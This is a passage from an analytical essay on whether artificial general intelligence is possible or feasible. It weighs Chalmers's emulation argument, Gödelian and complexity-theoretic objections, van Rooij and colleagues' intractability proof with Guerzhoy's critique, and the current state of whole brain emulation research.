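The lack of equations and a starting state is a problem only for feasibility, or at most for technical possibility. Landgrebe and Smith more or less agree. When they call AGI impossible, they mean that nobody will ever obtain the models it needs. They do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable when its equations are known, and they accept that their view is compatible with it being possible in principle to simulate a brain.

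The demand for an exact starting state is also too strict. A cup of coffee changes the state of a vast number of particles in a person's brain, and she can still do her job afterwards, so general intelligence cannot depend on the brain being in one exact state. Rapaport's review of Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book makes the related point that there is no generic brain to copy, and that an AGI only has to fall within the range of human ability. It might do so without imitating a brain at all. He compares AGI to self-driving cars, which have to be about as safe as human drivers, not mathematically perfect. These arguments don't supply the missing equations, but they do mean that a much cruder model might be good enough.

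Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment. But people cannot predict one either, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human brain can respond adequately to new situations without any preparation. An exact simulation would respond in the same way.

### Chalmers on emulation and evolution

Chalmers wanted a conclusion about what will happen, not just about what could. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. His emulation argument runs:

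1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A "defeater" is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. This definition is deliberately narrow, because the conclusion that there will be AI unless there are defeaters would be trivially true if anything that prevented AI counted as one.

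Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that people never had the capacity. If emulating a brain would cost a hundred times the annual output of the world economy, and this counts as a defeater, his conclusion remains true even if nobody ever builds an emulation. His clause about defeaters largely sets aside laws, money and public attitudes, which are the factors Nordmann adds when he moves from technical possibility to feasibility. So the argument, if it works, shows that AI will be technically possible within centuries but leaves open whether it will be feasible.

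Step 2 is the weak point. Chalmers supports it partly with the claim that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like. That claim is much the same as Deutsch's principle and doesn't establish a date, so the date has to rest on his other support, the steady progress of neuroscience and computing. Landgrebe and Smith's objection that nobody can obtain the equations matters much more here than it did against possibility in principle.

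In a reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers expected that people would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for any remaining structure that matters, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". He also replied that copying a brain by brute force, if practical, might require little theory of how it produces intelligence.

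Other objections concern whether a computer is the right kind of machine. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that an AI does not have to be a conventional computer. If brains use such processes, engineers might build machines that use them too. Searle denied that even a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain would understand anything. Chalmers replies by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, so his argument does not require the simulation to understand.

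His second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and that if evolution could do this, we can do it before long. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it. Engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight, so they should be able to produce such intelligence much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had drawn a comparison with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before people managed it.

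But the fact that evolution produced intelligence on Earth may tell us little about how hard intelligence is to produce. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone who wondered how hard it was for intelligence to evolve would still live on a planet where it had. The safety argument for the Brookhaven collider also failed to account for this kind of selection effect.

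This objection undermines the inference that intelligence is easy enough for engineers to produce. It doesn't challenge the physical possibility of intelligence, since even one success in 10^1000 attempts would establish that. The objection also doesn't apply to some evidence, such as octopuses, which evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors. We could have existed to ask the question even if they hadn't. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence might still be exceedingly hard to evolve, but that the evolutionary record should somewhat raise our confidence in human-level AI.

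Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing it would take to repeat evolution. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10^25. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so simulating a billion years of them in one year would take 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second. Simpler and more detailed models gave a range of 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer of the time could do 10^16. Engineers could skip much of the process, such as the evolution of immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. Chalmers accepted that these worries weakened the evolutionary argument, and gave it "a secondary role" behind the argument from emulation.

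### What a neural network can represent

Another argument comes from mathematics and concerns neural networks directly. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published proofs that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function. Landgrebe and Smith state a general version of the theorem. Each unit in the layer applies a fixed continuous function σ to a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose that σ is not a polynomial, that K is a closed and bounded set of inputs, and that f is a continuous function on K. Then for any margin of error ε > 0, however small, there is a network

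g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

such that g(x) differs from f(x) by less than ε for every x in K. A, b and C are the network's parameters. The theorem sets no limit on the number of units.

The case with one input and an S-shaped σ shows why this works. One unit can switch on when the input passes 0.3, and another can cancel it when the input passes 0.4, which leaves a bump between the two. Enough narrow bumps of the right heights can closely approximate any continuous curve. This would fail if σ were a polynomial such as x², because adding quadratics only gives another quadratic.

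One argument for AGI is that intelligent behaviour is a function from everything a person has seen and heard to what she does next. If this function is continuous, or nearly so, the universal approximation theorem implies that some neural network approximates it and would therefore behave intelligently. This shows at most that intelligent behaviour isn't beyond neural networks in principle, since the network might be too large to fit in the universe. A network can roughly trace a curve with one input by dividing the input into ten parts and fitting each part, but doing the same with 100 inputs takes a grid of 10^100 cells. More efficient networks often need far fewer units, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this is possible for intelligence.

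The theorem also does not show that training would find the right parameters. It guarantees that some very small network outputs next Saturday's winning lottery numbers, but nobody can use this to win the lottery. Training has a similar problem on a larger scale, because developers have a finite set of examples, and infinitely many functions fit those examples but differ everywhere else. The theorem guarantees that a network exists for each of these functions, including those that give perfect answers in training and nonsense afterwards. The examples, the design of the network and the training procedure determine which one gradient descent finds.

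Landgrebe and Smith make this objection too, and they are right. They accept that the capacity to represent functions is not the bottleneck, but add that the theorem applies to a fixed function on a bounded set of inputs, while living things face open and changing surroundings. This is less convincing as an objection to the network's existence, because a person's senses have a limited range and she lives for a limited time. Her possible histories therefore form a bounded set, and her changing responses can be part of one fixed function of her whole history. Someone who does not already know that function still has to learn it from a small sample of such histories. Landgrebe and Smith think that no sample could ever be good enough, because of the kind of system that people and their surroundings are. If they are right about that, the existence of a suitable network would not help anyone build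 AGI.

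## Arguments that no machine could

Like Landgrebe and Smith, some other sceptics go further than saying that nobody knows how to begin building AGI. They think that AGI conflicts with a theorem of logic, or with the limits of what any method can learn in a reasonable time. If one of these arguments works, it would give Floridi a reason to say "never", since not knowing how to build AGI isn't enough of a reason by itself.

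The claims vary a good deal in strength. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts objections to language models into five kinds. With small changes, the categories also fit objections to AGI on any computer.

- Uncomputable: no step-by-step procedure can do what people do, so no Turing machine can, however fast it is.
- Intractable: a procedure exists, but the time it needs grows too fast for anyone to use it on problems of realistic size.
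- Unlearnable: a practical program exists, but no training method could find it from a feasible amount of data.
- Unrepresentable: the kind of machine in question, such as a language model, cannot contain the program at all.
- Category error: what people do is not computation, so no program could do it.

Not all of these arguments would rule out AGI. If language models cannot represent or learn what people can, some other kind of machine still might. Guerzhoy also separates the claim that something is intractable, which calls for a proof, from the claim that it may be, which is a conjecture. He counts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's worry about the "frame problem" as a conjecture. For example, someone who hears that her office has moved has to change some beliefs, such as where to go on Monday, and keep most others. Working out exactly which beliefs to change is intractable in general, but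 people don't always get this right either, so a machine may not have to.

The phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues coined for language models in 2021, suggests that these models cannot represent the computations some tasks need. Guerzhoy takes it as a comparison with n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting which words have followed the last few. An n-gram model that looks back over a fixed number of words cannot add arbitrarily long numbers, because they may extend beyond those words. Large neural networks can represent far more than that, as the universal approximation theorem suggests. So the AI researcher Yann LeCun's complaint that language models lack a "world model", an internal model of how things behave, is better understood as a claim about learning. A big enough network could contain a world model, but training on text might not produce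 one. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of sceptical arguments come down to learnability, including some that sound much stronger.

Searle's Chinese room looks like a category-error argument, but it concerns understanding and leaves the machine's abilities alone. The arguments below are about ability.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G, about whole numbers, that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G, F could also prove that it had done so. That amounts to proving that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it does not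 prove G, and G is therefore true.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows minds are not machines. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that some machine can establish exactly the truths of arithmetic that a human mathematician can.
2. Everything this machine can establish forms a formal system, F.
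3. If F is consistent, it does not prove its own Gödel sentence, G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So she can establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts step 1.

Guerzhoy classifies this as an uncomputable claim. He adds that Penrose thinks human thought may still be computation in some wider sense, but not the kind a Turing machine can carry out.

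The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the standard reply, an objection to step 4, in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is, by step 1, the whole of her own mathematical reasoning, and she doesn't know that it is consistent. Very good mathematicians have been wrong about the consistency of their own axioms. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be truths of logic, before Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction.

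Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If the mathematician were such a machine, she could prove the "if" statement but not the consistency claim she needs to go further. As far as anyone can tell, human mathematicians are in this position.

Lucas answered that people are not inconsistent in the way a broken formal system is, because they give up a claim when they notice it leads to a contradiction. This is true, but a program can do the same. A program that withdraws earlier claims does not simply list the theorems of one fixed system, so step 2 would not apply to it. Alan Turing had already pointed out in a 1947 lecture that Gödel's result does not apply to machines that sometimes make mistakes, and that nobody should expect an intelligent machine to be infallible.

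The mathematician also has to know which system F is, or she can't construct G. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested that a person might be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. In his 1994 book, Penrose tried to get around this by supposing that the mathematician learned she was F, and deriving a contradiction. Chalmers objected in a review the following year that the contradiction comes from another assumption, that she knows her own reasoning is sound, which he argued is contradictory by itself whether or not she is a machine.

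Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, it is unclear how much this would matter for AGI. A full description of a person's mathematical abilities would be enormous, and no one has ever had to prove its Gödel sentence. A machine unable to prove that sentence could still match the median skilled adult at law, accounting and nearly all of mathematics. Penrose thinks ordinary understanding involves the same non-computational insight, but that is a separate claim about the brain, and Gödel's theorem does not support it.

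### Complex systems and a gamble

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, from "complex systems", whose parts depend on one another, whose behaviour depends on context, and whose set of possible states changes as energy keeps flowing through them. They count people as complex systems, along with their natural and social surroundings. A computer program implements a mathematical model, so they argue that if nobody can get an adequate model of a complex system, no amount of computing power will reproduce what it does. They don't claim that thought is uncomputable. Their argument is closest to the claim that it is unlearnable, but they apply it to models written by hand as well as trained ones.

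The most precise part of their case concerns ergodicity. A process X is ergodic, roughly, if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

Tossing a fair coin is ergodic. One person who tosses it a thousand times will get about half heads, and so will a thousand people who each toss it once.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, the player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is

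½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so the gamble seems to gain 5% a round. But over a long run, a player gets about one bad round for every good one, and the typical factor per round is

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5%. Suppose that everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000, but a player with 50 good rounds and 50 bad ones has 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for the average, and almost everybody else is ruined.

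They connect this to machine learning through the way developers train a model. Training minimises the average error on n examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. Developers use this figure to estimate the error that the model will make in use. The estimate is reliable only if the examples and the later situations come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up equally often in both. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the future will always contain situations that the training data do not cover. A model can then do very well in training and testing, and this guarantees nothing about how it will do afterwards. They conclude that nobody can ever sample human intelligence adequately.

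The gamble doesn't support this conclusion. Someone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out that there are two factors, 1.5 and 0.6, and that they come up about equally often. She can then calculate the average result and the typical one, and refuse to play. The players' wealth is non-ergodic, but the rule behind it never changes and is easy to learn. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, because those lack its regularity. The obstacle would then be irregularity, which a non-ergodic process need not have. They would need to show that human affairs have too few stable patterns to learn from, and this doesn't follow from the definition of ergodicity.

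They also move from "no guarantee of success" to "impossible", which is a big step. Someone who learned to drive in Ohio has no guarantee of coping with the traffic in Naples, but she probably will.

### Practical and logical impossibility

Rapaport, in his review of the earlier book, complains that Landgrebe and Smith waver between two meanings of "cannot": that no known mathematical method can model complex systems well enough, and that no such method could exist. He says they assert the second but have evidence only for the first. Landgrebe and Smith admit that mathematicians will discover new types of model. But they say that AGI would need a revolution more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that leaders in the field, among them the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport answers that this is an appeal to authority, and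 that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

He contrasts their case with the halting problem, where there is a proof of impossibility. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of the result. D runs forever if H's answer is that it stops, and stops if H's answer is that it runs forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. This proof covers every program anyone will ever write, including those based on mathematics nobody has thought of yet, and Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable argument.

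They might not mind, since they claim only that nobody will ever obtain the models. But then "mathematically impossible" is the wrong name for their claim, which is a prediction about what mathematicians and engineers will never find. Such a prediction has to be much less certain than a theorem.

Rapaport also replies that AGI doesn't need a perfect model. Every model leaves out most of what it represents, and he argues, following the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, that thinking has to do the same. A person who attended to everything around her could never act. The pilot of a hot-air balloon, for example, doesn't track the gas molecules in it. Landgrebe and Smith object that inadequate models of language lead to failures, such as answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question or not understanding a pun, but Rapaport points out that people do these things too.

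I think he is right about perfection, but this leaves open how good a partial model has to be.

A model that handles almost everything could still, on rare occasions, fail badly. Rapaport himself leaves open how large a gap is tolerable, and only experience with actual systems can settle that question.

### Whether people could learn either

A child also has only the past to learn from. People who grew up in the 1950s had never seen anything like a smartphone, and many of them now use one every day. If a changing, non-ergodic world made it impossible to learn enough from past examples, they should have been unable to learn to use one.

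*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why astronauts could think well on the Moon even though natural selection never prepared the human brain for it. The Moon has enough in common with the Earth that people can still learn from experience there. They would do badly in a universe where the future had no simple relation to the past. The actual world has regularities that carry over to new situations, and a machine could use them too.

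Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people don't learn the way neural networks do. They may be right, but as strict materialists they have to accept that people learn through some physical mechanism in the brain, which evolution shaped in past environments. They need a reason why no artefact could contain a mechanism that does the same job.

A narrower version of their objection still holds, but only against language models whose parameters stay fixed after training, not against machines in general. People keep learning as they act, while such a model can adapt only to the text it is given, which makes it more vulnerable than a person to changes in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories, which reflects the same weakness.

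### A theorem about learning human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a formal proof, which Landgrebe and Smith do not. They grant for the sake of argument that human thought is computation, so they accept that AGI is possible in principle, but they note, quoting Fodor, that flying pigs are too. They try to prove that nobody can build AGI in practice by machine learning. If they succeeded, they would supply the count of steps missing from Floridi's comparison with a calculation longer than the life of the universe.

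They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples of human behaviour as she likes, each consisting of a situation s and something that a person might do in it. The samples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that with probability at least δ(n)

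Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is therefore the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The margins δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. So Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed some of the time, and success only means beating random choice by a little.

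Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, so a method that takes 2ⁿ steps soon becomes useless as n grows. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that AI-by-Learning is intractable by comparing it with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone gets samples of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a fast program of at most a given length k predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. She has to work out which of the two is true.

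In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, although it sounds easy. A fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as some kinds of scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

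1. Give the method the strings and labels, as if they were situations and behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Test the program that comes out on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, they conclude that there is no fast learning method either.

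Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call today's systems "decoys" that look human only because people do not test them hard enough. They argue that building language, reasoning and perception separately would not help, because if engineers could quickly build the parts and join them, they would have a fast way to build the whole.

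### Any distribution, or the human one

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The informal problem concerns only the distribution that human behaviour produces. But step 1 of the reduction gives the learning method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with human behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on these samples. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so no contradiction would follow. The proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method has to succeed on every distribution, which the appendix to the original paper does require.

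The theorem shows that for any fast learning method, there is some distribution on which it fails. It does not show that every fast method fails on human behaviour. The first statement was already well known, and nobody who hopes to build AGI needs to deny it.

To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with image recognition. Nothing in the proof depends on the samples being human behaviour, so one could use labelled photographs instead and "prove" that learning to classify them is intractable. But neural networks learned to do this well in 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One could also "prove" that it is intractable to learn to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey, which takes only a little arithmetic.

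Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, because real engineers have worse data and must meet a higher standard than Dr. Ingenia. Guerzhoy answers that they made her task easier in those ways but harder by requiring her to handle any distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues also stress that the distributions are not completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to generate the samples. This restriction is too weak, because a fast program can also generate gibberish that no person would produce, or labels that come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards.

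People can encrypt messages with pen and paper, so one might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is unlearnable too. Guerzhoy agrees that no machine could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key. But other people can't predict them either, so an AGI would not have to.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning method has the same expected error when averaged evenly over all possible tasks. It concludes that there is no such thing as learning in general, independent of a particular range of tasks. This would be a problem for a machine that was supposed to learn anything whatever, but AGI only has to cover the range that people cover, and that range has a lot of structure. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, were built on the helpful assumption that a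 pattern such as an edge matters in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to rule out every method with equally suitable assumptions built in, which would first require a mathematical description of human behaviour.

An older result has the same gap. Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* (2016) recounts that in the 1980s David Chapman, a researcher at MIT, proved that no feasible, general method could let an AI plan for all contingencies. He concluded that human-level AI might be possible in principle but that none of the available approaches had much hope. His proof was a good reason to stop looking for a perfect general planner, but people do not plan for all contingencies either, so it does not rule out human-level AI.

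Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated their claim without answering Guerzhoy's objection. One of their points does not depend on the theorem. In a news item from Radboud University, they compare AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood what caused them. They are right that a system can imitate human behaviour without explaining it, and psychologists should take that seriously. But a system only has to perform well enough to count as AGI, just as sailors can use a tide table that doesn't explain the tides.

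Guerzhoy shows only that nobody has proved human behaviour intractable to learn. It might still be intractable, and good built-in assumptions for learning it might be impossible to find in practice.

### Evolution and childhood

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms with human-level language. Suppose that producing such organisms is intractable if P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. Then either the conjecture is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt the conjecture. So a sceptic who believes that people are wholly physical and relies on P ≠ NP to show that AGI is intractable may be assuming what she needs to prove.

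This is less convincing than his objection to the theorem. Intractability concerns a whole family of problems of growing size, and evolution only had to succeed once. A delivery company may find the best route around its own twenty stops without having a fast method for every possible map. Human intelligence could likewise be an easy case of a problem that is hard in general, and then P ≠ NP could be true without anything very unlikely having happened. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* makes a similar objection to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's reasoning about proteins. Living cells fold only the proteins that evolution happened to find, so their success does not show that folding is easy for every possible protein.

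Guerzhoy also dismisses too quickly the possibility that the evolution of intelligence was an unlikely event. He mentions that a selection effect might explain it, and Shulman and Bostrom's example shows how. If intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10^1000, intelligent observers would still find themselves on a planet where it had evolved. Even if evolution's search was tractable in the technical sense, it took billions of years and a whole planet, and engineers don't have those resources.

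The argument by van Rooij and colleagues requires human intelligence to be a hard case, and their theorem does not show that it is.

Children are better evidence than evolution against the conclusion of van Rooij and colleagues. A newborn cannot speak, reason about money or tell why someone has left the room angry. Twenty years later, after limited experience, she can do all three, and her behaviour is human-like in nearly every situation. If thought is computation, as they grant, then her brain learned this by computation, so at least one feasible method can learn human behaviour at the scale at which people display it.

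A child learns from more than a list of situations and behaviours. She can act, see what happens and ask questions, but engineers could give a machine the same opportunities. The more serious difference is that evolution has already shaped her brain for the task. Engineers have to find a starting point that works about as well, which may or may not require understanding the brain.

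## Does ignorance of the brain leave no way to build it?

Floridi says that nobody knows how to begin building AGI, and the reason he stresses is that people understand very little about their own brains. His argument depends on the claims that people cannot yet explain how a brain produces intelligence, and that nobody can build a general intelligence without first explaining the natural one. The first claim is true and may stay true for a long time. The second is much weaker, because engineers could do without that explanation in at least two ways. They could copy a brain without a theory of how it works, or they could set up a process that finds an intelligent program for them.

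### What it takes to copy a brain

Chalmers's emulation argument assumes that people will be able to emulate a brain on a computer within centuries. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was almost entirely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews how far researchers have got.

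Like the roadmap, their review separates emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal steps, down to some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would either remember the holiday or report that it didn't.

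The work starts with a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. The pictures have to be sharp enough to show every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

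A wiring map leaves out most of what the cells do with their signals. Electron microscopes reveal little of the chemistry that determines how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. To model a brain, researchers therefore also need molecular data, as well as recordings from living brains to set the model's remaining parameters and check its behaviour. Electrodes can record every spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron fires, but only from a few thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, has covered about a million neurons in a mouse but is usually too slow to distinguish individual spikes. By late 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and about half of a worm's neurons.

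The model also needs a computer to run on. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on the level of detail. It is easy to see where the low end comes from. In the simplest useful model of a spiking neuron, the neuron adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. This takes between 4 and 40 operations per millisecond. At 10 operations, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain need

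8.6 × 10^10 × 10 × 1,000 ≈ 10^15

operations per second, and the synapses need more. The American supercomputer El Capitan can do about 1.7 × 10^18. That is over a thousand times the low estimate, but it would have to be more than 500 billion times faster to reach the high one.

Whether computers are already fast enough depends on which biological details matter, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as unresolved. Those details might include the direct electrical links between some neurons, the brain's many non-neuronal cells, or the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of their work, identifies a lack of experimental data as the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms.

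### Worm, fly and mouse

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens, John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical ones. Nearly forty years later, nobody had fully emulated the worm. An essay published with the State of Brain Emulation Report mentions the obvious objection that, while there is still no convincing digital worm, there seems to be little hope of copying anything bigger.

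The best attempt Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm (2024), which places a detailed model of 136 of the worm's neurons in a simulated body. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does, but this is only one of many things worms do.

Progress has been slow partly because the worm's wiring map poorly predicts how signals travel between its neurons. When researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often did not follow the routes the map suggested. Some of the worm's chemical messages spread outside the synapses, and no published model includes them. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age.

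Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing needed to map them, but correcting its work took 33 person-years. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 review, and his colleagues published a model of nearly the whole brain. They gave every neuron the simple leak-and-fire rule. They used the map to set the strength of each connection, and each neuron's predicted chemistry to set whether it excited or inhibited its neighbours.

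Shiu and colleagues had to fit only one remaining number, the strength of a single synapse. They set it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would strongly drive a neuron that extends its feeding tube. They then compared the model's predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments on flies, and 91% of 164 predictions were correct. One correct prediction, that a little-known group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, was new.

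This is some evidence that a coarse copy can be good enough, which the simulation argument needs to support the feasibility of AGI. The evidence is limited because feeding and grooming are among the fly's best-understood behaviours. The model has no body and cannot learn, and its neurons do not fire until someone stimulates them.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece researchers have densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, which is fewer neurons than a fly's brain has but about ten times as many synapses. By January 2025, people had checked only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals out of these neurons.

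Human correction is also the main cost of mapping a brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for correction. An AI system called PATHFINDER has since made correction 84 times faster on high-quality images. With the same speedup across the whole mouse brain, correction would cost about $80–250 million.

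Recording from the mouse's neurons is difficult because brain tissue scatters light, which limits microscopes to imaging individual cells within a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. Better software doesn't solve this problem. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will have to infer what most neurons do from their structure, after first learning how to do this in smaller animals.

The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is less than a millionth of the whole. Some projects have simulated networks the size of a human brain, including one with 86 billion neurons that ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But its builders estimated the connections from brain scans that cannot show single cells, so it is not a copy of any particular person's brain.

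According to the summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect human emulation to happen eventually, though probably not for a few decades. These forecasts come from people who want the work to happen, and the worm is a good reason to be cautious about them. Still, the researchers can list what they lack and estimate what much of it would cost, so they have some idea how to begin.

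### What neuroscience could learn from a chip

Copying a brain would not necessarily explain it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502, which ran early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had worked out from microscope photographs how the chip's 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip perfectly and record every transistor as it started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

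The researchers first searched the chip's wiring map for different types of component, much as neuroscientists sort neurons into types. The analysis found several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

Then they disabled the transistors one at a time, which is similar to studying people with brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected some games but not others, because each helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that one game happened to need during the test and another did not. A careless researcher might have concluded that some of these transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

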